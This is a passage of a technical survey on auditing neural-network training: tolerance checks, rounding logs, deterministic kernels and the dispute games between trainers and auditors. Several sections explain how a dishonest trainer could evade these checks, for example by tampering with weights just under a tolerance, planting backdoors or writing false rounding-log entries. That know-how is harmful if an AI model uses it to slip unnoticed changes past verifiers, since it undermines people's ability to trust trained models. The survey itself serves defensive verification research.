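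The scheme assumes that the auditor is honest, and that the initial weights are either random, which the auditor checks with a statistical test, or come with their own proof. It also assumes that a cheater wants to do less computing than honest training takes. This last assumption doesn't fit a trainer that does all the work and also plants a backdoor. Such a trainer might need to change the weights only slightly, and the auditor checks large changes. Jia and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting δ to the average size of a few updates, which would allow tampering about as large as one ordinary training step in every segment.

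Accepting results within a tolerance also takes more storage. A hash can't show that two sets of weights are close, so the trainer must keep the weights themselves. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough in their experiments, and many trainers already save that many. For a model with 8 billion weights, 200 checkpoints would take 6.4 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that comparing weights at every step needs over 140 times as much storage as their own method, which makes results match bit for bit.

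Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed that such proofs can be forged.

### Testing what a model has just seen

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make fewer replays necessary. Their "proof-of-training-data" relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises the examples it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

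memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on d

This is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then fades. An auditor who has the checkpoints and the claimed data can look for this peak in every segment just by running the model, which takes less compute than training it.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used published checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with up to a billion weights. Sampling 1% of the data in each segment took 1.3% as much computation as the training run. The test could distinguish honestly reported segments from ones where the trainer had secretly left out as little as 5% of the data.

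Choi and colleagues' test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. To detect additions, they replay segments of training and accept results that differ by a small distance. This worked when they added 5% unreported computer code to one segment, but the auditor still has to pick the right segment. They acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights.

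The memorisation effect may not always appear either. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that it holds in general. Choi and colleagues found it stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when a trainer might well prefer to tamper.

### How large can an honest rounding error be?

Both schemes compare whole sets of weights, using a threshold that someone has to calibrate. TAO, by Yao and colleagues, instead sets a tolerance for each operator. One way it does this is by calculating the largest error that rounding could cause.

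Take a sum of n terms. A processor that adds a and b returns (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ is the relative rounding error and is never larger than a constant u. For FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding three terms in order gives

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂) = (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + x₃(1 + δ₂)

Each term picks up one factor (1 + δ) for every addition it passes through. In a sum of n terms, that is at most n − 1 factors, whatever the order or grouping. A product of m such factors is at most (1 + u)ᵐ. Since 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u) and (1 − u)ᵐ ≥ 1 − mu, the product differs from 1 by at most

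γₘ = mu/(1 − mu)

provided that mu is below 1. Applying this to every term gives the bound

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ γₙ₋₁ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

For 4,096 terms in FP32, γ is about 0.00024. If every term is 1, the true sum is 4,096 and the bound allows an error of about 1. If half the terms are 1 and half are −1, the bound still allows an error of about 1, even though the true sum is 0 and FP32 computes it exactly. The bound holds on any hardware that follows the standard rounding rules, but it is very loose when positive and negative terms cancel, as they often do in neural networks.

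Yao and colleagues also use a tighter version of the bound, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and have a mean of zero. The errors then mostly cancel, so γ grows with the square root of n instead of n. At a confidence of at least 99.93%, γ is about 4u√n, which makes the bound 16 times tighter for 4,096 terms.

They work out similar bounds for other common operators, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They don't carry the bounds from one operator to the next, because the worst-case errors would accumulate and the bound at the end of a deep network would allow almost any result.

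### Measured thresholds and the dispute game

TAO's other tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four Nvidia GPUs (an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100). For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs and recorded the percentiles of the differences, from the 1st to the 100th. They kept the largest value at each percentile and multiplied it by three as a safety margin.

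Setting thresholds on percentiles of the differences limits how many numbers can be off as well as how far. Suppose an operator's threshold is 10⁻⁶ for the median difference and 10⁻⁴ for the largest. A few numbers may then differ by as much as 10⁻⁴, but at least half must differ by no more than 10⁻⁶.

Yao and colleagues designed and tested the system for inference. The model's owner first commits to the weights, the operator graph and the thresholds. A provider then runs the model on a client's input and commits to the output. An auditor that repeats the work and finds a difference above the thresholds can start a dispute game like those in the earlier sections, but without requiring equal hashes.

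The provider splits the graph into consecutive pieces and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The auditor reruns the pieces and picks the first one whose output is outside its thresholds, accepting the provider's results up to that point. They then split that piece in the same way, and repeat until a single operator remains. For BERT-large, a language model with a few thousand operators at most, this took about 11 rounds with two pieces per split and about three with 12 or more. Across four models, the auditor's computation in a dispute was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of running the model once.

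The last operator can go through two checks. In the first, the provider must prove that its output is within the theoretical bound or lose its deposit. An output within the bound may still be dishonest, so in the second check a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the provider's output is within the measured thresholds. The committee must have an honest majority. Since its members rerun only one operator, it can be larger than a group of trainers that each repeat a full run.

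### What the attacks achieved

The four models were ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, all in FP32. On Qwen3-8B, the provider's deterministic settings added 0.3% to the running time. For the two language models, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds, but the gap was much smaller for ResNet-152.

Yao and colleagues then simulated a cheating provider that knows all the tolerances. They added small, optimised changes to the outputs of operators throughout the network, keeping each change within the operator's tolerance, to try to make the model give a different answer of their choice. The success rate depended on the probability the model had originally assigned to that answer.

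| Model | Measured thresholds | Bound assuming independent errors | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

With measured thresholds and the threefold safety margin, none of the 1,250 attack attempts per model succeeded, which is good evidence for TAO as an inference check. But TAO's protection against a careful attacker comes from the committee, because the theoretical bounds alone let some attacks on Qwen3-8B through, and the strict version let through many more.

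Honest runs raised no false alarms on 1,000 inputs. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.3%.

### From inference to training

Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by finding first the disputed step and then the disputed operator, but they report no training experiments. Allen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TAO, still listed validating training as an open research question in August 2026.

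Training differs from inference mainly in that any discrepancy the auditor accepts becomes part of the next step's input, whereas inference starts from the same committed weights each time.

This is a problem even when everyone is honest. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on identical data, with all other randomness removed, and slightly changed one copy partway through. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the two copies to clearly different solutions. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same result for an early change of 10⁻⁷, about the size of an FP32 rounding error.

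The effect faded quickly as training went on, and Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones. The distance between copies also didn't show the exponential growth that a simple model of chaos would predict. A tolerance on the final weights might therefore work for some fine-tuning jobs, but it looks hopeless for training from scratch.

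Tolerances also undermine the halving game between two trainers, because the game can find a disputed step when neither trainer cheated. Suppose the tolerance is 1, and the states of two honest trainers, A and B, are 0.9 apart after one step and 1.1 apart after the next. The referee sees a match followed by a mismatch and replays the step. It gets A's result when it starts from A's state and B's result when it starts from B's.

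An auditor can avoid this by starting every replay from the trainer's own recorded state, as in proof-of-learning. Differences caused by hardware then can't build up between checks, but changes that a dishonest trainer makes on purpose still can. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the tolerance for a single step would have to be about 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. A trainer who shifted the weights by that much in the same direction at every step could cover the whole distance in 1,000 steps, and the run had 78,000. Training on the agreed data would probably pull the weights back somewhat, but the auditor would have no grounds to object to any single step.

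Attacks on TAO that failed under the measured thresholds still moved the model, on average, up to 12% of the way to the attacker's answer. This does no harm in inference, because the answer stays the same. In training, a similar shift could enter the weights, and the trainer could add another at the next step. Yao and colleagues found that differences between honest executions didn't build up from operator to operator within a single pass through the model, but that doesn't settle what happens over thousands of updates.

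Some training operations also magnify rounding differences. Adam's first update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. If rounding turns a gradient of 10⁻⁶ into −10⁻⁶, the weight moves just as far in the opposite direction, so the tolerance must be wide enough to accept a difference of about twice the learning rate.

The right tolerance also depends on the number format. TAO's experiments used FP32, while language models usually train with many values in BF16, for which the unit roundoff u is 65,536 times larger. When two honest runs produce values on either side of a BF16 rounding boundary, the rounded results can differ by almost 0.8%. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 steps would produce about eight false alarms in a full replay of 80,957 steps.

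### Limiting the total

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, tested tolerances in actual training to confirm that a trainer had followed the rules of differential privacy, which limit the influence of each training example and add noise to hide it. Untrusted GPUs compute the gradients. An area of the CPU that the trainer can't tamper with applies the updates and recomputes a random 10% of the steps.

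On most steps, GPU and CPU results from honest training differed only slightly. On some tasks, however, the difference was ten times larger than usual on a few steps, typically because an example's gradient was right at the size limit. A single tolerance small enough for the ordinary steps would stop honest runs, but one large enough for the rare steps would allow a cheater that larger deviation on every step.

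Ge and colleagues therefore add the difference they find at each checked step to a running total, and stop the run if the total exceeds a limit. When a step's difference is unusually large, they recompute that step in higher precision, and they allow only a fixed number of such steps. A trainer can still cheat a little on each step, but only until the total exceeds the limit.

The remaining room for cheating is measured in units of the largest gradient the rules allow, roughly the effect of one completely forged step. The limits for a whole run were 5.5 units for RoBERTa, 9.5 for GPT-2 and 2.5 for an image classifier, and a cheater has at most a 5% chance of exceeding them unnoticed. These limits are small for runs of thousands of steps. Forged steps that exceed the tolerance are caught if they are randomly checked. The chance of detection is only 10% for one such step, but 98.5% for 40.

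The overhead was 4.4% to 14.9% on the language tasks. In the attacks Ge and colleagues tried, 50 forged steps improved the model's accuracy by less than one point on most tasks. But these attacks imitated a trainer that wants a more accurate model, and the researchers don't claim to have covered every attack. Inserting a backdoor might take much less forgery. The ledger depends on the limit that differential privacy puts on gradient size, so ordinary training would need some other cap on how much a single step can change the model.

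### The argument over tolerances

The main advantage of tolerances is that everyone can use the hardware and software they already have. In TAO, the provider runs the vendor's own fast kernels, and an auditor can use a different GPU model, which makes it easier to find auditors independent of the trainer. Crude cheating, such as substituting a smaller model or secretly using a coarser number format, usually produces differences far outside any reasonable tolerance, so a tolerance check may be enough for a client who mainly worries about skipped work.

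Checking whether two results agree within a tolerance requires the actual numbers, so checking one checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model means sending 32 gigabytes of weights instead of a 32-byte hash. Someone also has to measure the thresholds again when new hardware or software changes how much honest runs differ. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, until the thresholds are updated, a new device or library could cause disputes between honest parties. Ge and colleagues need a new calibration for each new type of GPU, and new limits for longer runs.

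TAO's committee also weakens the guarantee. Refereed delegation with matching bits needs one honest trainer and a referee who can run one operator. When a result falls between the measured thresholds and the theoretical bound, TAO needs most of the committee to be honest, and a careful cheater would aim for that range.

For a client worried about backdoors, the more serious objection is that a dishonest trainer can alter results without exceeding the tolerance. Published tests show that such alterations are too small to change a model's answer in a single run, but not that they are too small to plant a backdoor over thousands of training steps. A trainer that stays within the tolerance leaves no evidence to distinguish it from an honest one with a different GPU.

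## Recording the trainer's rounding decisions

A tolerance check tolerates the differences between two honest runs. Srivastava and colleagues remove those differences, so the auditor can go back to comparing hashes. Their trainer computes at higher precision than the client asked for, rounds away the extra digits, and records which way it rounded certain values in a *rounding log*. An auditor with a different GPU uses the log to round the same way.

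### Why rounding alone fails

In the experiments, the client wants FP32 weights, and both parties compute in FP64, which stores 52 significand bits instead of 23. Changing the reduction order usually affects only the last few of the 52 bits. Each party rounds the outputs of every layer to FP32, in both the forward and the backward pass. Rounding discards 29 bits, which usually removes the differences between the two parties' results.

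Sometimes, though, rounding makes a difference bigger. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with smaller formats, adding three numbers in FP32 and rounding to FP16:

(10.02 + 13.162813186645508) + 0.2 ≈ 23.3828144, which rounds to 23.390625

(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.162813186645508 ≈ 23.3828125, which rounds to 23.375

The two sums differ by only about 0.000002, but the second is 23.3828125, exactly halfway between two neighbouring FP16 numbers. It rounds down under the usual rule for ties, while the first, which is just above the midpoint, rounds up. Rounding makes the difference 8,192 times larger.

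A training step produces so many outputs that a few will straddle a midpoint in this way. When Srivastava and colleagues trained in FP64 and rounded to FP32 without further correction, the weights on different GPUs still diverged.

### Up, down or ignore

For every output, the trainer logs "up", "down" or "ignore". It logs "ignore" if the output was already within a threshold τ of its rounded value. The auditor computes and rounds the same output, and if the log shows the opposite direction, it uses the logged direction instead.

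Here is how this works when rounding to two decimal places with τ = 0.003:

| Trainer's value | Auditor's value | Log entry | Auditor's own rounding | Auditor's final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34501 | 2.34499 | up | 2.34 | 2.35 |
| 2.34401 | 2.34399 | down | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 2.34001 | 2.33999 | ignore | 2.34 | 2.34 |

Only the first row needs a correction. The last row shows why the log needs an "ignore" entry. There, the trainer rounded down to 2.34 and the auditor rounded up to 2.34, so they already agree. If the trainer had logged "down" and the auditor had followed it, the auditor would have gotten 2.33.

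The threshold has to suit the hardware. Let d be the largest difference between two GPUs' results for the same layer and input, and s the spacing between neighbouring numbers after rounding. Srivastava and colleagues require

d < s  and  d < 2τ

The second condition prevents the error in the last row if the auditor also ignores the log whenever its own value is within τ of a representable number. A wrong correction could then happen only if the two values were on opposite sides of the same representable number, each more than τ from it, and therefore more than 2τ apart.

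The threshold τ can't be too high either. If the trainer's and auditor's values fall on opposite sides of a midpoint, the trainer's value may be as little as s/2 − d from the number it rounds to. τ must be smaller than that, or the trainer will log "ignore" when the auditor needs to know which way to round.

Srivastava and colleagues find the threshold τ by running each type of layer on pairs of GPUs, collecting the cases where the two rounded differently, and searching for the highest value at which the trainer would have logged a direction for all of them. The result was 0.305 of the FP32 spacing for a convolution, 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.499 for two kinds of normalisation layer. If values are spread evenly between neighbouring FP32 numbers, a trainer using 0.465 logs a direction for about 7% of a linear layer's outputs and "ignore" for the rest.

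Five entries fit into one byte, because five three-way choices have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a byte has 256 values. With down as 0, ignore as 1 and up as 2, the byte is

c₁ + 3c₂ + 9c₃ + 27c₄ + 81c₅

This takes 1.6 bits per entry, close to the minimum of 1.58 for three equally likely values. Long runs of "ignore" compress further.

### The auditor and the judge

A client that suspects the trainer turns to an auditor, which might be a non-profit organisation or a competing provider. The trainer hands over the random seeds, the checkpoint interval, the rounding settings and the log. The auditor then trains the model again, correcting its rounding as it goes, and builds a Merkle tree of checkpoint hashes.

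If the two roots differ, the parties use bisection to find the first disputed checkpoint. The judge can examine the disputed stretch and penalise either the trainer or an auditor who raised a false alarm. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a judge might be able to repeat one pass through the data, which in their GPT-2 test would be the entire training run. But they timed their system with a checkpoint every five steps, so a judge would have to replay only five. A judge with a different GPU would also need the rounding log for those steps.

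The client can hire several auditors, and a single honest auditor is enough to detect cheating. However, auditors see the weights, so a provider that fine-tunes a secret model would accept only auditors it trusts.

### Results on three GPUs

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on the same two models and three GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) that had produced different weights in ordinary training. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch for 100 passes through 50,000 small images, and fine-tuned GPT-2 for one pass through 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights for every pair of GPUs.

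| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Log after packing and zip compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor, on average | 25 | 21 |

The trainer thus took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as without the method, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These ratios probably understate the slowdown. The paper doesn't give the precision of the baseline, and 24 seconds for a batch of 64 small images is far too slow for ordinary FP32 training. If the baseline already used FP64, the ratios leave out the slowdown from switching to it, which can be large because all three GPUs do FP64 arithmetic at 1/32 of their FP32 speed or less.

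Even so, the method is much faster than a cryptographic proof. Training and auditing one step of VGG-11 took 6 seconds, while proving one step of a smaller version with Kaizen took 22 minutes.

The auditor used fewer than one in four million log entries. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the log could be far smaller if the trainer could predict which values another GPU would round differently.

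They also tried rounding more coarsely. Each bit they dropped doubled the spacing between representable numbers, which should halve the number of straddled midpoints. For ResNet-50, the corrections per step fell from 25 to 12, then to 5, about 4, and finally none. With five bits dropped, neither model needed any corrections, and the test loss hardly changed, though training took longer. Dropping the log on this evidence would be risky, because a single uncorrected value in tens of thousands of steps would change the final hash.

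A rounding log can't correct differences in random numbers. To make dropout match on every GPU, the researchers generated long random sequences in blocks of at most 40,960 numbers.

### How large the log becomes

The log grows with the number of outputs, so its total size is roughly

steps × batch size × outputs per example × 1.6 bits

where the outputs include those of the backward pass. Srivastava and colleagues' own formula agrees with this, apart from the packing, if its term for the size of the dataset counts batches instead of examples.

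At 20 megabytes per step, the GPT-2 job's roughly 2,150 steps would produce 43 gigabytes of logs. At 96 megabytes per step, the ResNet-50 run's about 78,200 steps would produce 7.5 terabytes. The trained ResNet-50 model's weights take up only 92 megabytes in FP32.

Srivastava and colleagues' estimate of a 140-fold reduction in storage is for GPT-2 and assumes that the trainer would otherwise save 2.78 gigabytes at every step. A trainer that saved its state only once every 140 steps would need no more space than the log. For ResNet-50, the weights are about as large as one step's log, so the log takes almost as much space as a checkpoint at every step.

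Large batches make the log bigger relative to saved copies of the training state. GPT-2's log takes about 39 kilobytes per token. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on 4.72 million tokens per step, so at the same rate each step would add 184 gigabytes, and the run's 80,957 steps would add about 15 petabytes. The true figure would probably be several times higher, because a larger model has more outputs per token. A model with a billion weights has a training state of 12 gigabytes, including Adam's values, and saving it after every step of the same run would take about 1 petabyte.

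*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares rounding logs with its own method for a fine-tuning job of a million steps on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The job changes only 24.9 million of the weights, but the auditor still needs log entries for the whole model. The paper estimates that the logs would need 1,149 times as much storage, which implies about 57 terabytes against 50 gigabytes, and that the overhead of verification would be 4.75 times as high.

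Most of that storage gap arises because OVIG saves the trained weights only every 2,000 steps. Saving them at every step would take about 100 terabytes. OVIG also provides a different guarantee, since a committee with an honest majority replays only a random sample of the intervals, 5% in this comparison, and accepts gradients that differ by less than a calibrated limit. Su and colleagues report that none of their attacks succeeded, but a trainer could still tamper with an interval that nobody samples.

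A trainer might not need to store the log. If its run is deterministic on its own hardware, it can save ordinary checkpoints and recreate the log from them for any stretch that an auditor wants to replay. This would suit spot checks, but for a full audit the trainer would have to repeat the whole run.

### Could the trainer steer the model?

The auditor follows the trainer's rounding instructions, so a dishonest trainer might choose its roundings to influence the model. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use. The trainer finds the n values where the auditor will be close to a rounding midpoint, computes the 2ⁿ models that different roundings would produce, and delivers the one it prefers.

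Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, since all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. The trainer also has few values to choose from. Changing the GPU altered the models' outputs by a distance of 0.26 on average, while changing the data order altered them by 5.3, so a client who would accept any random data order is unlikely to object to a model that differs only in its roundings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

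The first argument is the strongest. The second depends on how the auditor uses the log. When both parties are honest, their results fall on opposite sides of a midpoint for about 21 values per step, but a dishonest trainer can write false entries for other values. The auditor's procedure, as printed in the paper, doesn't check whether the auditor's own value is near a midpoint before copying the log, so a false entry could push almost any output to the next FP32 number. Even if the auditor applied the threshold to its own values, it would accept false entries for about 7% of a linear layer's outputs.

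The auditor can close most of this gap by counting its corrections. An honest GPT-2 step needs a few dozen at most, so thousands would be evidence of tampering. With a limit of 50 corrections per step, for example, the trainer could shift at most 50 outputs, each by about one part in ten million. This leaves far less room for tampering than a tolerance, which lets the trainer shift every value a little.

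The comparison with data order is weaker, because nobody was choosing the roundings in the runs that produced those distances. A client who accepts a random order hasn't agreed to let the trainer try many orders and choose the one it prefers. When a model trains from scratch, one tiny early change can lead to a clearly different result, so a trainer could run the job many times with different roundings and pick a favourite. If one honest run in 100 has a property the trainer wants, finding one would take about 100 attempts. This search would take a lot of compute, and it's very unlikely to produce a backdoor with a secret trigger.

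### Verde's objections

In their paper on Verde, Arun and colleagues raise three objections to rounding logs. The first, which is correct, is that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra bits. In FP64, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0 or 1 depending on the order of operations, and no rounding to FP32 makes the two results equal.

For a sum of 4,096 terms, the standard worst-case bound keeps two FP64 results within a quarter of an FP32 step of each other, unless the terms cancel to less than about 1/16,000 of the sum of their absolute values. Such extreme cancellation is rare in training, but it can occur when an output is close to zero. The measured threshold of 0.305 for convolutions implies that two GPUs' FP64 results differed at least once by a fifth of an FP32 step or more. If the difference becomes too large, the hashes don't match and an honest trainer may be accused of cheating.

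Arun and colleagues also object that the method rules out training in low precision, which saves memory and time. That is true of the version that Srivastava and colleagues tested, but the idea could work with smaller formats. According to Badash and colleagues, Nvidia's Tensor Cores already multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products to an FP32 total. A trainer could log how it rounds these totals to BF16. The totals would have only 16 extra bits instead of 29, so results from different hardware would straddle a rounding midpoint roughly 8,000 times as often. For GPT-2, the trainer would log about 170,000 corrections per step, and a dishonest trainer could hide many more false entries among them.

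The third objection, the size of the logs, is the most serious for large models. The experiment's logs took 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights, but Arun and colleagues mistakenly give the model's size as 1.5 billion. A model that large would need a much larger log for the same batch, so their mistake makes the logs look more practical than they are. Badash and colleagues, two of whom helped invent rounding logs, also name storage as the main drawback, and have since turned to emulating GPU arithmetic on ordinary processors.

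Arun and colleagues concede that their own RepOps library is slower, taking 1.6 times the normal training time for a Llama model with a billion weights. The two figures come from different models and GPUs, and the uncertain baseline for rounding logs makes them even harder to compare.

### Runs on several GPUs

All these results are for training on one GPU at a time. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work, and nobody appears to have published an extension since. In principle, GPUs could exchange their partial sums in FP64, then round the total and log the rounding direction. But this would double the amount of data exchanged compared with FP32, and the partial sums would have to stay unrounded until they were added together.

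Researchers have since replayed multi-GPU training bit for bit without needing a rounding log. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition, within each GPU and between them, while Rhyner and colleagues computed sums exactly, so the order no longer mattered.

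## Fixing the order of arithmetic on every device

RepOps, the library Gensyn wrote for Verde, makes every device add the same numbers in the same order and follow the same rules wherever hardware normally differs. All devices then round the same way, so an auditor doesn't need a rounding log to copy the trainer's roundings.

RepOps fixes the order of arithmetic but can still use the thousands of parallel threads that make GPUs fast. A matrix product consists of many separate sums, and only the order within each sum affects the bits of the result, so different threads can compute different sums at the same time.

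### A parallel kernel with one order of addition

Let A be a matrix with M rows and K columns, and B one with K rows and N columns. Their product C has M × N entries, each a sum of K terms. Arun and colleagues compute it like this:

```
for every row i and column j, in any order or all at once:
    total = 0
    for k = 1, 2, ..., K, strictly in this order:
        total = total + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
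    C[i,j] = total
```

If K is 4 and the products for one entry are p₁ to p₄, every device computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄. The result doesn't depend on which thread does the additions or when.

Large matrices provide enough parallel work to fill a GPU. A 2,048 × 2,048 result has about 4.2 million entries. If each thread computes 16 of them, the kernel needs about 262,000 threads, more than the roughly 221,000 that an A100 can keep active at one time. A 256 × 256 result needs only 4,096 threads, so most of the GPU sits idle, and RepOps can't split each sum across several threads to use the rest.

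Gensyn can still tune the kernel for each GPU. As long as each thread goes through k in sequence, the number of entries per thread and the size of the blocks loaded into fast memory affect only the speed.

The auditor only needs every device to make the same rounding errors. A fixed order doesn't make the result more accurate. For example, adding thousands of terms one after another has a larger worst-case rounding error than adding them in a balanced tree.

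Any other fixed grouping would also work, and a tree suits parallel hardware better. Yang and colleagues built a balanced tree into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Of 27 kernels they tested on Nvidia's GB300 and H100, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose the order, and five ran faster. Yang and colleagues also wrote a checker that compares the compiled code of two kernels, for either Nvidia's or AMD's instruction sets, and checks whether they always give the same bits. It may miss some matches but never reports a false one. An autotuner can then search the matching kernels for the fastest.

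### One convention for each remaining difference

Devices differ in more than the order of addition. For example, some use a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, while others use separate multiply and add instructions, which round twice. Donaghy and colleagues chose separate instructions for RepOps, so they switch fusion off when compiling for CPUs and call explicitly unfused instructions on GPUs. Using fused multiply-add everywhere would also work, provided that every device supports it.

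Apple's GPUs treat subnormal numbers (tiny values close to zero) as zero, so RepOps makes Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors do the same for both the inputs and the results of each operation. Donaghy and colleagues say their general rule is to make every device behave like the least capable one. Supporting a new device with some other limitation could therefore change the results on all the others, so a client's specification should name the version of RepOps.

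Functions such as exponentials and cosines differ because each manufacturer's library approximates them in its own way. RepOps has its own versions of exp, sin, cos and tanh, which carry out the same basic operations in the same order everywhere. As a simple illustration, a library could approximate eˣ near zero by

1 + x × (1 + x × (1/2 + x/6))

Any two devices that comply with IEEE 754 get the same bits from these steps, although the answer is only approximate.

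RepDL, an earlier library that Microsoft Research released in 2023, takes a stricter approach. It combines a fixed order of addition with *correct rounding*, which means returning the floating-point number closest to the true value (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025). Only one answer is then acceptable, even if two devices use different formulas to find it. Correct rounding takes extra work when the true value lies almost exactly halfway between two floating-point numbers. Arun and colleagues, who adopted the approach and extended it to language models, credit RepDL as the first open-source library to make operators reproducible by controlling the order of operations. According to its code repository, RepDL is an academic project and not for production use.

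### Random numbers without a running state

In 2025, RepOps still relied on the generators built into PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. These give different numbers on different hardware.

An ordinary generator keeps an internal state and updates it after every draw. Donaghy and colleagues replaced this with a *counter-based* generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and a position:

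uᵢ = f(seed, i)

The function f scrambles its inputs, much as a hash function does. Such functions typically use integer arithmetic, which involves no rounding.

Suppose a dropout layer has a million values and needs a random number for each. The thread handling value 700,000 calculates f(seed, 700,000). It gets the same number whether the device uses one thread or 100,000, and it doesn't need the other threads' results. The seed or the position must also depend on the training step and the layer, or dropout would switch off the same values every time.

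### What RepOps cost in 2025

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch's usual kernels on Nvidia GPUs. Multiplying large matrices took 60% to 70% longer with RepOps on an RTX 3090 and about 35% longer on a T4. For 256 × 256 matrices, the overhead was around 200%. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of less than 30% for large matrices, which doesn't match these measurements.

They also timed three language models. An overhead of 100% means that the job takes twice as long.

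| Model | GPU | Inference overhead | Training overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA only) |

DistilBERT does badly because its matrices are small and it uses several operators that Arun and colleagues hadn't optimised. They attribute the T4's poor results on Llama-1B to its smaller and slower memory. None of their GPUs had enough memory to train all of Llama-8B's weights in FP32, so they timed LoRA fine-tuning instead.

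A typical client would see a larger slowdown than these figures, which are relative to FP32 training. Most language models train largely in BF16 on Tensor Cores, where an A100's peak speed is 16 times its ordinary FP32 peak. Despite Arun and colleagues' objection to rounding logs, the version of RepOps they tested didn't support low precision either. They chose FP32 because more hardware follows the IEEE standard for it than for FP16. Gensyn has since added 8-bit integer multiplication and multi-GPU training for Open-1B, whose training took several times as long as ordinary BF16 training.

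### Cheaper systems that fix less

Most engineers who want repeatable arithmetic want it to find bugs or to stabilise reinforcement learning, rather than to catch a dishonest trainer. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generated. One program usually generates the answers and another trains on them. The two should assign the same probability to each word, but they often add numbers in different orders, so the probabilities can differ. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 30 billion weights. With the ordinary programs, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, whereas a run in which the two programs' results matched bit for bit reached 36.7%.

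In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published *batch-invariant* kernels for inference, which compute each sum within one processor of the GPU, in an order that doesn't depend on how many other requests are in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs, with an overhead of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version with an overhead of 34.35%.

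These kernels don't help if the number of GPUs changes, because tensor parallelism divides the sums in new places. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by using one tree both within and between GPUs. With eight partial sums, the grouping is always

((t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)) + ((t₅ + t₆) + (t₇ + t₈))

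One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can each compute half, and four can each compute one pair. RepOps' sequential order would be much harder to split across GPUs, because the second GPU would have to wait for the first one's total.

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave a different output for each of the 12 combinations. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of different outputs to about eight on average, and adding the tree reduced it to one. Inference took 22% to 63% longer than normal.

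Training also has a backward pass, where making attention deterministic can slow the computation substantially. The GPU assigns each block of the input to one processor, but all the processors add to a shared set of gradient totals. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which the processors add their contributions in order of block number, so some have to wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this could reduce the throughput of the backward pass by 37.9%.

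Their remedy is to start each processor at a different point. With four processors and four totals, T1 to T4, the schedule is:

| Turn | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 | Processor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
| 2 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T1 |
| 3 | T3 | T4 | T1 | T2 |
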